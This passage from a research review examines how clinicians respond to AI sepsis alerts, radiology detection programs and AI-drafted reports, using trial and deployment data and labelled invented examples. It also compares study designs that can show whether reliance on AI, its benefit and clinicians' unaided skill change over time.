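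Clinicians chose the model's combination of treatments in 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and in 33% when they did not. They made only 24 decisions without the advice, so chance could explain the difference. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it gave explanations, but they did not follow it more often.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Twelve negotiated, the researchers' term for accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying others. One physician, for example, would have given fluids first and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. An experiment that records a single decision counts this as partial disagreement, even though the patient might still receive everything the AI recommended.

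The experiment can't show whether clinicians relied on the AI too much or too little, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. It also began with the clinician looking at the patient's data and the advice together, as did the more recent experiment on respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues. On a ward, an alert can fail before that point if nobody opens it.

### How many alerts are false

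Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original Epic model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model generated alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

By those figures, about 12% of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. In most of those sepsis cases, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

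Epic disputed the analysis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the disagreement to different definitions of when sepsis begins and criticises Epic for relying on billing codes.

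Some of the model's apparent performance also depended on what doctors had already done. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model's reported performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that depends on such orders often comes when doctors already suspect sepsis.

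The second version of the sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version.

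Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area while it ran silently. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, and 24 when they checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what staff would experience if the tool alerted them each time the score was high.

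Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours, but this can make the alerts less accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour mute reduced the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can block a later one, when the patient is developing sepsis. But they tested the general version of the model, and tuning it to local patients would probably improve the results.

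These error rates reverse the pattern from breast screening. In most of the experiments described earlier, at most about half of the advice was wrong. On the wards that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The model is right about most patients overall, but staff notice only the alerts. I infer that laboratory studies understate how sceptical clinicians become about such alerts.

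### Who responds

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. COVID-19 patients had begun to arrive a few weeks earlier. The study also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

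Clinicians responded much better to TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The TREWS researchers say in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts.

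| Tool and setting | Patients or encounters flagged | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Epic model, one large health system in 2023 | Not reported | Staff acknowledged 13% of alerts |
| TREWS, five US hospitals | 6.7% | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those |
| SCREEN, five Saudi hospitals | 14.6% | Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients, physicians for 72% |

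TREWS may do better because it sends fewer alerts. After feedback from clinicians, its designers set it to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. The 2026 commentary also credits the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. But the percentages measure different actions, and clicking to acknowledge an alert takes less thought than deciding whether the patient has sepsis.

A low rate of agreement isn't necessarily a sign of under-reliance, because rejecting a false alert is correct. In the TREWS deployment, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the criteria for sepsis in a later review of the records, and roughly a quarter of those for patients who did not. Because many more patients did not meet the criteria, they accounted for about half of all confirmations.

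The records don't show whether each of these was a case of over-reliance, a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong, or a real case of sepsis that the criteria missed.

### Why a prompt response can look life-saving

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a non-randomised study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS identified before they received antibiotics. Freethink reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the system, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

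This result is weaker evidence than it looks because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if a patient with sepsis lacked typical symptoms, or if the alert arrived in the evening or at night. Patients with unusual symptoms may be harder to treat, and care may be worse in general during a short-staffed night shift. Either could raise mortality among patients whose alerts nobody confirmed, even if the alerts had no effect.

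Here is an invented example in which confirming the alert saves nobody. Ten per cent of patients with typical symptoms and 20% of those with unusual symptoms die, whether or not a clinician confirms the alert promptly.

| | Prompt confirmation | No prompt confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 56 deaths among 560 (10%) | 14 deaths among 140 (10%) |
| Unusual symptoms | 24 deaths among 120 (20%) | 36 deaths among 180 (20%) |
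| All patients | 80 deaths among 680 (11.8%) | 50 deaths among 320 (15.6%) |

Overall mortality is about a quarter lower when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert, but only because they confirmed more of the alerts for patients with typical symptoms. Researchers can adjust for symptoms if the record contains them, but the record may not show that a nurse was worried or that the doctor on duty was unusually good.

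If a patient dies 30 minutes after an alert, clinicians have had little time to confirm it. Unless researchers allow for this, very early deaths will tend to raise the death rate among patients whose alerts weren't confirmed.

A doctor who confirms a sepsis alert is also partly deciding to treat the patient. Doctors who confirm sepsis usually order antibiotics soon afterwards, and those who dismiss the alert have less reason to. So if patients with confirmed alerts get antibiotics faster, that doesn't show that the alert caused the doctor to act. To find that out, researchers need to compare them with similar patients for whom the software calculated an alert but did not display it.

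### Randomised trials

Few studies have tested whether sepsis alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning tools in emergency care measured clinical outcomes after deployment.

The review that describes the TREWS study also covers two randomised trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, the software flagged possible sepsis to clinicians and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The pharmacist may account for part of the benefit. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only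 from 50 to 46 minutes, but there was little delay to remove.

SCREEN was far larger, with 60,055 patients on 45 wards. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the intervention and groups of wards adopt it in random order. The alert ran silently on each ward until researchers made it visible. They compared all patients on wards where the alert was silent with all patients on wards where it was visible, whether or not anyone responded to it. This comparison avoids the problem with confirmed alerts.

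Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4% of patients who triggered a visible alert received an order for intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those who triggered a silent one. For a lactate test, which helps to identify severe sepsis, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. Staff acknowledged alerts for nearly three-quarters of flagged patients, but only about one in seven flagged patients had either response within 12 hours. Some may have been tested or treated already, and others did not need it, but acknowledgement of an alert is a poor guide to whether the patient was treated.

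In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The raw and adjusted results differ because visible alerts were more common later in the trial, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the visible-alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent-alert group. The adjusted analysis allows for changes over time, but it may have missed some of the pandemic's effects on wards.

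The adjusted result may overstate the benefit. It implies one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or roughly 140 deaths in total, but only about 330 more flagged patients received early fluids than would have at the rate seen with silent alerts. Fluids alone are very unlikely to have prevented that many deaths, though antibiotics or closer observation may also have helped.

Visible alerts may have caused harm too. Patients on those wards had higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis (by 20%), triggering an emergency call for cardiac arrest (24%) and developing *Clostridioides difficile* (30%), a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. More of the flagged patients received new antibiotics (80.8% against 72.2%). However, infections with drug-resistant bacteria fell, which would be surprising if the alerts had simply led to antibiotic overuse.

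*Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 NHS patients in England, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups that introduced the tools. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, which also adjusted for the mix of patients and admission patterns, found a significant reduction associated with the alert in only one of four groups.

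Alerts for other conditions may work better. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians received warnings about hospital patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death, and the trial met its primary outcome. The University of Maryland, Baltimore is running a much larger stepped-wedge trial, *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*, with a planned enrolment of 150,000 participants. It tests two scores, one for sepsis and one for general deterioration.

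### When image-reading results should carry over

Four features of the work help predict whether clinicians will respond to a ward alert as they do to a mark on an image.

| | Breast screening | Colonoscopy | Sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advice arrives | On an image the reader is already assessing | On live video the endoscopist is already watching | Pushed to staff who may be busy elsewhere |
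| False flags | Over 90% of AI flags that readers had not raised themselves led to no cancer diagnosis | The endoscopist can inspect each box at once | 74–87% of flagged patients with Epic's second version |
| When the truth is known | Weeks after a recall, but possibly years after a miss | Days after removal, but perhaps never for a missed growth | Hours or days, though experts disagree on the definition |
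| Who is accountable | One or two readers, sometimes a consensus group | The endoscopist | The physician, often after a nurse passes on the alert |

The predictions below are inferences, because none of these studies compared the same clinicians' responses to image marks and ward alerts.

Sending clinicians advice automatically makes them more likely to see it, but not more likely to act on it. Penda's Kenyan clinics switched from advice on request to automatic alerts, and officers still left most valid red alerts at least partly unresolved. Results from image-reading studies should carry over best when a doctor has already opened the patient's record and is considering sepsis. They are much less useful for predicting whether a nurse with eight other patients will open the alert.

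The share of false alerts matters less than how much work it takes to check them. Most flags in breast screening are false too, but readers in the Scottish evaluation dismissed many within 30 seconds. Checking for sepsis can mean examining the patient, drawing blood and waiting for results. Even if experienced clinicians reject false alerts as readily as false marks, the alerts can still harm patients by taking up staff time. Laboratory studies usually measure diagnostic accuracy, which would not show this harm.

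Feedback on sepsis alerts arrives quickly but can mislead. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a false alert and the patient recovers, the alert seems to have been right, as the meaningless label did in the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues. The doctor's response can also make the alert count as correct in the hospital's records, because the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a culture and antibiotics. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, although an earlier version had already been sending alerts. I expect that feedback will fail to correct misplaced trust in sepsis alerts, as it did in the laboratory.

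Shared accountability is hard to reproduce in an experiment with one clinician. On a ward, a nurse may believe an alert but fail to persuade the physician, or each may assume the other has dealt with it. Clinicians with settled habits may be less likely to follow bad advice, as perhaps happened in the antibiotic-switching experiment, but different professions on the same ward may have different habits.

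The most serious error in the mammography experiments was missing a cancer that the program had not marked. The absence of a ward alert should be less reassuring than an unmarked mammogram, because staff do not usually check for alerts before deciding whether a patient looks ill. But if staff come to expect a warning for every case, the effect could be large, since Epic's second version misses 40% of sepsis cases at the threshold Wong and colleagues used. Researchers could use SCREEN's data to help test this, by comparing how quickly wards with visible and silent alerts treated sepsis patients who never triggered an alert.

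## Does reliance change over months and years of use?

Clinicians may treat an AI tool quite differently once they have used it for a year. The largest study of this is *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which analysed 117,063 CT scans from eight sites in a US academic health system between 2012 and 2024, signed by 389 radiologists. The sites installed a program to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, between August 2019 and July 2022.

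When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert containing the key image, with a heat map over the suspicious area. If it finds no clot, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In practice, the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of the flagged scans when the alert arrived, so the program worked more as a second opinion than as a way of sorting the queue.

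On average, the 169 radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones, across the 53,880 scans with a recorded AI result. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept a negative result more readily than a positive one, but much of the gap arises because the program cleared far more scans than it flagged. In every 1,000 scans, it flagged about 107 and cleared 893. Radiologists rejected about 17 of the flags and diagnosed a clot in about 16 of the cleared scans. The number of disagreements was therefore similar in each direction, but 17 is a much larger share of 107 than 16 is of 893. Two equally skilled radiologists working independently would show a similar gap.

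Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They continued to diagnose clots in 2–3% of the scans that the program had marked negative.

### Learning or deference

Radiologists may have learned which flags to believe, or they may have become less willing to question any of them. An invented example shows why we can't tell which from the rejection rate. Suppose the program produces 1,000 flags a year, 850 true and 150 false, and radiologists reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the second.

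| | Year one | Year two, if they learned | Year two, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected | 140 | 115 | 56 |
| False flags accepted | 10 | 35 | 94 |
| True flags rejected | 160 | 5 | 64 |
| True flags accepted | 690 | 845 | 786 |
| All flags rejected | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions | 170 | 40 | 158 |

Radiologists who learned now reject almost no true flags and still catch most of the false ones. Those who deferred reject 60% fewer flags of each kind. Both groups agree with the program 88% of the time, but those who learned accept 35 false flags and those who deferred accept 94. Each accepted false flag could lead a patient to take blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, for a clot that isn't there.

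Even the radiologists who learned accept more false flags than in the first year. Those who deferred now make slightly fewer mistakes overall, because most flags are true and they had been rejecting too many. Whether their patients are better off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a death rate above 30% for untreated pulmonary embolism and below 10% with treatment. If those figures applied to every clot, missing one would usually be worse than accepting a false flag, but radiologists probably disagree with the program mostly about small or doubtful clots.

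The researchers consider both explanations and add a third, that hospitals may give radiologists reasons to agree with the program. A radiologist who rejects a flag leaves a record that could look bad if the patient turns out to have a clot. Radiologists who accept flags to avoid this rely more on the program even though their trust in it hasn't increased.

### The missing diagnosis

Researchers need to know which flags were true, including those that radiologists accepted, to tell learning from deference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used software to extract the diagnosis from the radiologist's signed report and had no independent diagnosis to compare it with. If a radiologist accepted a false flag, researchers could therefore see only that the two agreed. Like most routine records, the data also lack the radiologist's opinion before the alert, although the radiologist had usually opened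 the scan by then.

Repeat scans offer a partial check, but the published percentages imply that only 26 of roughly 500 patients whose flag a radiologist rejected had another scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the program both found a clot in eight of the 26, neither found one in 17, and only the radiologist found one in the remaining patient.

Some of those eight clots may have formed after the first scan. A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first flag was false, because clots can dissolve. Of the returning patients whose first clot had been found by both the radiologist and the program, only 36% had a clot that both found on the second scan, presumably because treatment had worked for many of the others.

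*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study at Northwell Health, another US health system. Researchers collected 32,501 scans over 18 months, and chest radiologists re-examined every scan on which the program and the original radiologist had disagreed. When the original radiologist had rejected a flag from the program, the reviewers agreed with the radiologist 85.6% of the time.

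In the invented example, 96% of the rejected flags are false if radiologists have learned, compared with 47% if they have deferred. Northwell's figure is closer to 96%, which is encouraging, but it comes from a different health system and isn't broken down by year. The reviewers also looked only at disagreements, so they could not find false flags that radiologists had accepted, which are the main harm from deference. The study's estimate that radiologists using AI caught 99.2% of clots has a similar weakness, because the review would not have found clots that both the radiologist and the program missed.

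Death rates can't show whether radiologists' growing agreement with the program was safe, because other conditions changed after it was installed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% before installation to 5.1% afterwards, a larger difference than chance would easily produce. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and many more emergency patients, so there is little reason to blame the program for the rise.

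### Staff, sites, software and patients

The rejection rate could also have fallen without any radiologist changing their behaviour, for example if the most sceptical ones left. The yearly figures cover whoever was working at the time. Of the 309 radiologists who signed scans before installation and the 187 who did so afterwards, only 107 appear in both groups.

The mix of sites also changed. The researchers counted years from the first installation in 2019, when only the three largest sites had the program. Smaller sites joined from July 2020, and the yearly average gives each site equal weight. Some of the fall could therefore come from adding sites where radiologists rejected fewer flags from the start.

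Improvements to the program could also explain the change. During the study, the developer improved the interface and integrated the program more closely with the queue and the image viewer, though the researchers say the program's core functions stayed the same. If radiologists would have rejected 300 of 1,000 flags, and an update had also removed 205 of those 300, they would reject 95 of the remaining 795, or 12%, while judging scans exactly as before.

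The number of diagnoses gives some reason to take this seriously. The program flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share was steady while radiologists went from rejecting 30% of flags to rejecting 12%, they should have diagnosed clots in about two more patients per 100 scans, nearly a fifth more than the usual ten. The researchers saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide some of the increase, and a lower rate of clots among the patients scanned could have offset it. But the diagnosis rate would also have stayed level if the program had stopped producing doubtful flags. Publishing the share of scans flagged in each year would help to settle this.

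Changes in the patients are less likely to explain the fall in rejections. Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before installation and 75% afterwards, but the rejection rate fell similarly among emergency scans alone. Radiologists also went from reading an average of 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, and the extra practice may have made them better at recognising clots, with or without the program's help.

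### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists varied widely around the average. At the 95th percentile, they rejected about 65% of the program's flags at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much before returning to more independent judgement.

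I doubt we can learn much about individual radiologists from the extreme rejection rates. The half of the 169 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 1,920 between them, which would produce about 205 flags, or two or three each over the whole period. A radiologist with two flags can only have a rejection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Splitting the data by year leaves even fewer flags per radiologist, so some very high and very low rates would appear even if all the radiologists had the same habits.

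Women accepted 88.4% of flags and men 82.0% (p = 0.037). The researchers compared several characteristics, so one such difference could easily be chance, and accepting more flags isn't necessarily better or worse. Years of experience had no clear relationship with agreement. In laboratory studies, experience usually reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the agreement rate could fail to show this benefit because it counts true and false flags together.

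The software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the program's key image before signing the report. Radiologists who did so least often (for 8% of flags) and those who did so most often (for 45%) both accepted 81% of flags. Those in between, who did so for about a quarter of flags, accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did so least ignore the program, while those who did so most check it closely and find reasons to disagree. The pattern is uncertain because there were few flags per radiologist, but if it is real, radiologists who ignore the program and those who check it closely can have the same agreement rate.

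### Seven batches of draft reports

Researchers can observe some of the change in reliance in a laboratory study that lasts longer than one session. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong and colleagues had five radiologists interpret 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. For each image, research software called KARA-CXR drafted a description that the radiologist could approve or edit.

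Average time per case fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over the study, and the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, or about six more in every 108 if the batches were equal in size. According to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), radiologists found 68.9% of drafts acceptable for normal X-rays but only 52.6% for abnormal ones. A larger share of normal X-rays in later batches would therefore have raised approval too, but that share would have had to grow by about 34 percentage points to explain the whole rise, which seems unlikely.

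Here, too, radiologists may have learned when the drafts were good enough, or they may have become less careful about correcting them. The faster times are equally hard to interpret, because people speed up at almost any repeated task and the published accounts don't indicate that a comparison group read the same batches without drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers as saying that approving more drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports". They also call for studies in real clinics of whether long exposure changes how readily radiologists accept a draft.

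At these speeds, a radiologist would need only about five hours to read all 756 X-rays. This suggests that people's use of a tool can change noticeably within the equivalent of a working day, but it doesn't show whether they would keep approving more drafts over the following months.

### Lung nodules at two Beijing hospitals

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 185,044 routine CT reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals. The hospitals had introduced programs that find and measure lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer, and help write the report. The researchers measured how much junior radiologists' drafting time for chest reports changed after the programs arrived, and compared this with the change for scans of other parts of the body, where the radiologists had no such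 help. All the radiologists had worked at the hospitals both before and after the programs arrived, which avoids much of the staffing problem in the pulmonary embolism study.

Beijing Anzhen Hospital introduced its program in January 2019. Compared with the trend for other scans, drafting a chest report took 0.7 minutes less in the first year and 2.7 minutes less in the second. Tsinghua Changgung Hospital introduced its program in June 2021 and contributed only one year of data. Drafting there took 0.9 minutes longer, but chance could explain the increase (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1).

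The researchers suggest that radiologists at Changgung, who were less experienced, needed longer to adapt. That is plausible, but the hospitals also bought their programs from different companies. The combined estimate, an increase of 0.9 minutes, is hard to interpret because most of the chest reports written before AI came from Changgung, where drafting was quicker, and most of those written afterwards came from Anzhen.

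Drafting can get faster without greater reliance on AI, because a program that measures nodules and writes text saves time even for a radiologist who checks everything. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of accuracy at the same hospitals, helps distinguish the two by comparing junior radiologists' drafts with the final versions by senior colleagues. The table combines the two studies' results for Anzhen. Figures marked "about" are my calculations from the published rates.

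| Beijing Anzhen Hospital | Before AI | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to draft a chest report | 9.2 | 8.5 | 6.6 | Not reported |
| Minutes to draft other CT reports | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 | Not reported |
| Missed nodules (false negative rate) | 8.4% | 7.1% | About 4% | 4.1% |
| Wrongly reported nodules (false positive rate) | 2.4% | About 7% | 13.3% | About 9% |
| Drafts with nodule findings corrected by a senior | 4.7% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 6.1% |

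In the second year, junior radiologists worked much faster and missed fewer nodules, but they also reported many more nodules that their seniors removed. I would expect this if they had started to accept the program's marks with less checking. The partial recovery in the third year looks more like learning. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the trend in corrections could be due to chance and the pandemic changed who came for chest scans.

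The standard of comparison may also have changed, because senior radiologists could see the program's output too. A false nodule that both the junior and the senior accepted would count as correct. The share of patients with a nodule in the final report rose from 39% to 55% after the program was introduced. If the program works at all, some of that increase must come from better detection, but some could come from senior radiologists deferring to the program, which this method can't measure.

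None of these studies tested radiologists without AI after they had become used to it, so they can't show whether unaided skill declined as it appeared to in the Polish colonoscopy study.

### One session at each stage

Suppose researchers had tested the radiologists in the invented example once a year, using scans with known diagnoses. In year one, the radiologists would have accepted 7% of false flags and rejected 19% of true ones. The researchers would probably have concluded that radiologists trust AI too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a real experiment with a similar result, in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

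In year two, radiologists who had learned would accept 23% of false flags and reject fewer than 1% of true ones. Those who had deferred would accept 63% of false flags and reject 8% of true ones, and the researchers would report severe over-reliance. Each session would accurately measure behaviour at the time, and the second would show whether radiologists had learned or deferred, which the hospital's records don't show. Neither session alone would show a change, so it is useful to repeat the test with the same people. If behaviour then stabilised, as the real rejection rate did, sessions in later years would give similar results.

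An experiment that stopped after the first batch of chest X-rays would have overestimated how long radiologists need with AI drafts and underestimated how often they approve those drafts. At Anzhen, a test in the first year would have found about a quarter of the time saving seen in the second. At Changgung, a first-year test would have found no saving, and there are no second-year data to show whether that was temporary.

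Differences in how familiar participants are with a tool could explain some of the disagreement between laboratory studies, even when they test the same kind of decision. Experiments with simulated programs necessarily measure how people behave when a tool is new to them. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, which are a poor substitute for a year of seeing a program succeed and fail.

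## Which study designs can show whether reliance effects persist?

Researchers studying whether reliance effects persist need separate measurements of whether the benefit of working with AI lasts, whether over-reliance grows, and whether unaided skill declines.

Researchers can test whether the benefit lasts by comparing clinicians with and without AI over the same period, then repeating the comparison after months of use. To test whether over-reliance grows, they need cases where the AI was wrong and the right answer is known from another source. Agreement rates alone can't show this. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists agreed with the program more over time, but nobody could tell whether they were right to. To test whether unaided skill declines, researchers have to switch the AI off and compare its users with clinicians who never had it, because practice and changes in patients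 also affect results.

The three answers can differ. An endoscopist could use a good program sensibly for years and still get worse at working without it. De Jong (2026) argues in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that measures of trust and reliance may not show such a loss.

Comparing people who chose to use AI heavily with people who did not is also risky. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, but they may already have been weaker at the puzzles. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about clinicians. Harder cases probably attract more support, so poor performance after heavy use doesn't show that the support caused it. Most of the designs below therefore assign people to work with AI at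 random or according to a timetable.

| Design | What researchers compare | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated laboratory tests | The same clinicians on new test cases, months apart | All three, away from patients |
| Crossover with washout | Each clinician with AI and without it | Aided benefit |
| Long cluster-randomised trial | Clinicians or hospitals with and without AI | Aided benefit |
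| Stepped-wedge rollout | Sites with AI and sites still waiting for it | Aided benefit, until the last site adopts |
| Random AI-on and AI-off days | The same clinicians on different days | Aided benefit, and unaided skill if other clinicians never use AI |
| Randomised withdrawal | Clinicians who lose the AI and those who keep it | Aided benefit after long use, and unaided skill if other clinicians never had AI |
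| Interrupted time series | Monthly results before and after AI arrives | Aided benefit, or unaided skill if some cases stay without AI |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes at sites with AI and at sites without | Aided benefit, or unaided skill if some cases stay without AI |
| Audit of AI errors | Decisions on cases the AI got wrong, year by year | Over-reliance |

### Testing the same clinicians again

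Researchers could test clinicians shortly before a hospital introduces an AI program, then again after three months, one year and two years. In each session, clinicians would judge some cases alone and others with the program, including cases where its advice is wrong. This is the only design in the table that can answer all three questions by itself.

Clinicians may remember the answers if researchers reuse test cases, but a new set that is harder can make it look as if they have lost skill. Researchers can avoid both problems by preparing several sets and randomly varying the order in which clinicians receive them. They also need a comparison group that takes the same tests but has no access to AI at work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged news items with an AI's help. The researchers acknowledge that a group doing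 the same task without AI would have helped show whether people lost skill.

A laboratory study may overestimate or underestimate over-reliance. If the error is the same in every session, the measured change between sessions is still accurate. But clinicians who have grown careless at work may concentrate during a test, and the researchers would then miss the change.

Remedies for over-reliance also need to be tested over repeated sessions. Prompts that make people reason before they accept AI advice have reduced over-reliance in single sessions, but de Jong warns that people may learn to answer them without thinking, as they do with frequent warnings.

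In a crossover study, each clinician works both with and without AI, in random order. The washout between the two periods helps clinicians forget the images, but they will still remember what they learned from the AI. Suppose radiologists find 70 of 100 cancers alone and 80 with AI, and weeks of seeing the AI's marks would raise their unaided score to 75. Radiologists who start without AI would find 10 more cancers once they get it, while those who start with AI would find only 5 fewer once it is removed. The average difference is 7.5, which understates the real benefit of 10. If the radiologists had instead become dependent on the AI and their unaided score had fallen to 65, the average would be 12.5, which overstates the benefit.

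*Improving the impact of AI in practice* (Wyatt, 2024) lists this carryover among the biases that designers of decision-support trials need to know about. A longer washout won't remove it if the learning is permanent. To study persistence, researchers could instead measure the carryover by adding a group that works without AI in both periods. If the clinicians who started with AI do better or worse than this group in the second period, the difference measures the carryover.

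### Randomising clinicians and hospitals

Carryover also affects trials that randomise patients, because the same doctor treats some patients with AI and others without it. Cluster randomisation largely avoids this problem by assigning each clinician or hospital to work either with AI or without it.

To show whether reliance effects persist, a cluster trial has to run for a long time, with results broken down by months of use. An average gain of 5 percentage points could be a steady 5 points, or 8 points in the first half of the trial and 2 in the second. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult included patients treated over only a few months, so it provides little evidence about persistence.

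A much longer trial randomised 77 Chinese hospitals and included 21,603 stroke patients admitted between January 2021 and June 2023. BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026) reports that patients had 27% fewer strokes, heart attacks and related deaths over 12 months when hospitals had a program that analysed brain scans and recommended treatments. Researchers followed the patients for those 12 months, but doctors may have used the system for more or less time. Comparing patients admitted early and late in each hospital's period of use would show whether the benefit lasted, but not whether doctors followed wrong advice more often.

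Changes in staff or software can also widen or narrow the gap between the two groups, and clinicians in the control group may start using a chatbot on their phones. The gap would shrink if AI users got worse or if the control group improved, so researchers should publish each group's results over time as well as the difference.

Hospitals may prefer a stepped-wedge rollout, like the one in the Saudi sepsis trial, because every site eventually gets the tool. This is also the design's main weakness for studying persistence, because once the last site starts, none are left for comparison. If four groups of wards adopt AI after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, the first group will have used it for only nine months when the last one starts. Researchers who want to know the effect after two years then have to assume what would have happened without AI.

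The usual analysis of a stepped-wedge trial also assumes that the effect appears at once and stays the same, so it can't show whether the effect persists. Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect for each period since adoption, but they need more sites to do this precisely, and only the sites that adopted earliest contribute data on the longest periods.

### Switching the AI off

A computer can decide at random each morning whether the AI will be on. The same clinicians then treat similar patients with and without it for as long as the study continues. Here are invented results for a group of endoscopists.

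| Patients with an adenoma found | First month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
| AI-on days | 34% | 34% |
| AI-off days | 28% | 24% |
| Difference | 6 points | 10 points |

The difference between AI-on and AI-off days has grown because patients on AI-off days are worse off than at the start, while patients on AI-on days are no better off. Researchers who looked only at the difference would mistake this for a growing benefit. The decline could reflect dependence on AI or a change in patients. To tell which, researchers need results over the same year from endoscopists who never used AI.

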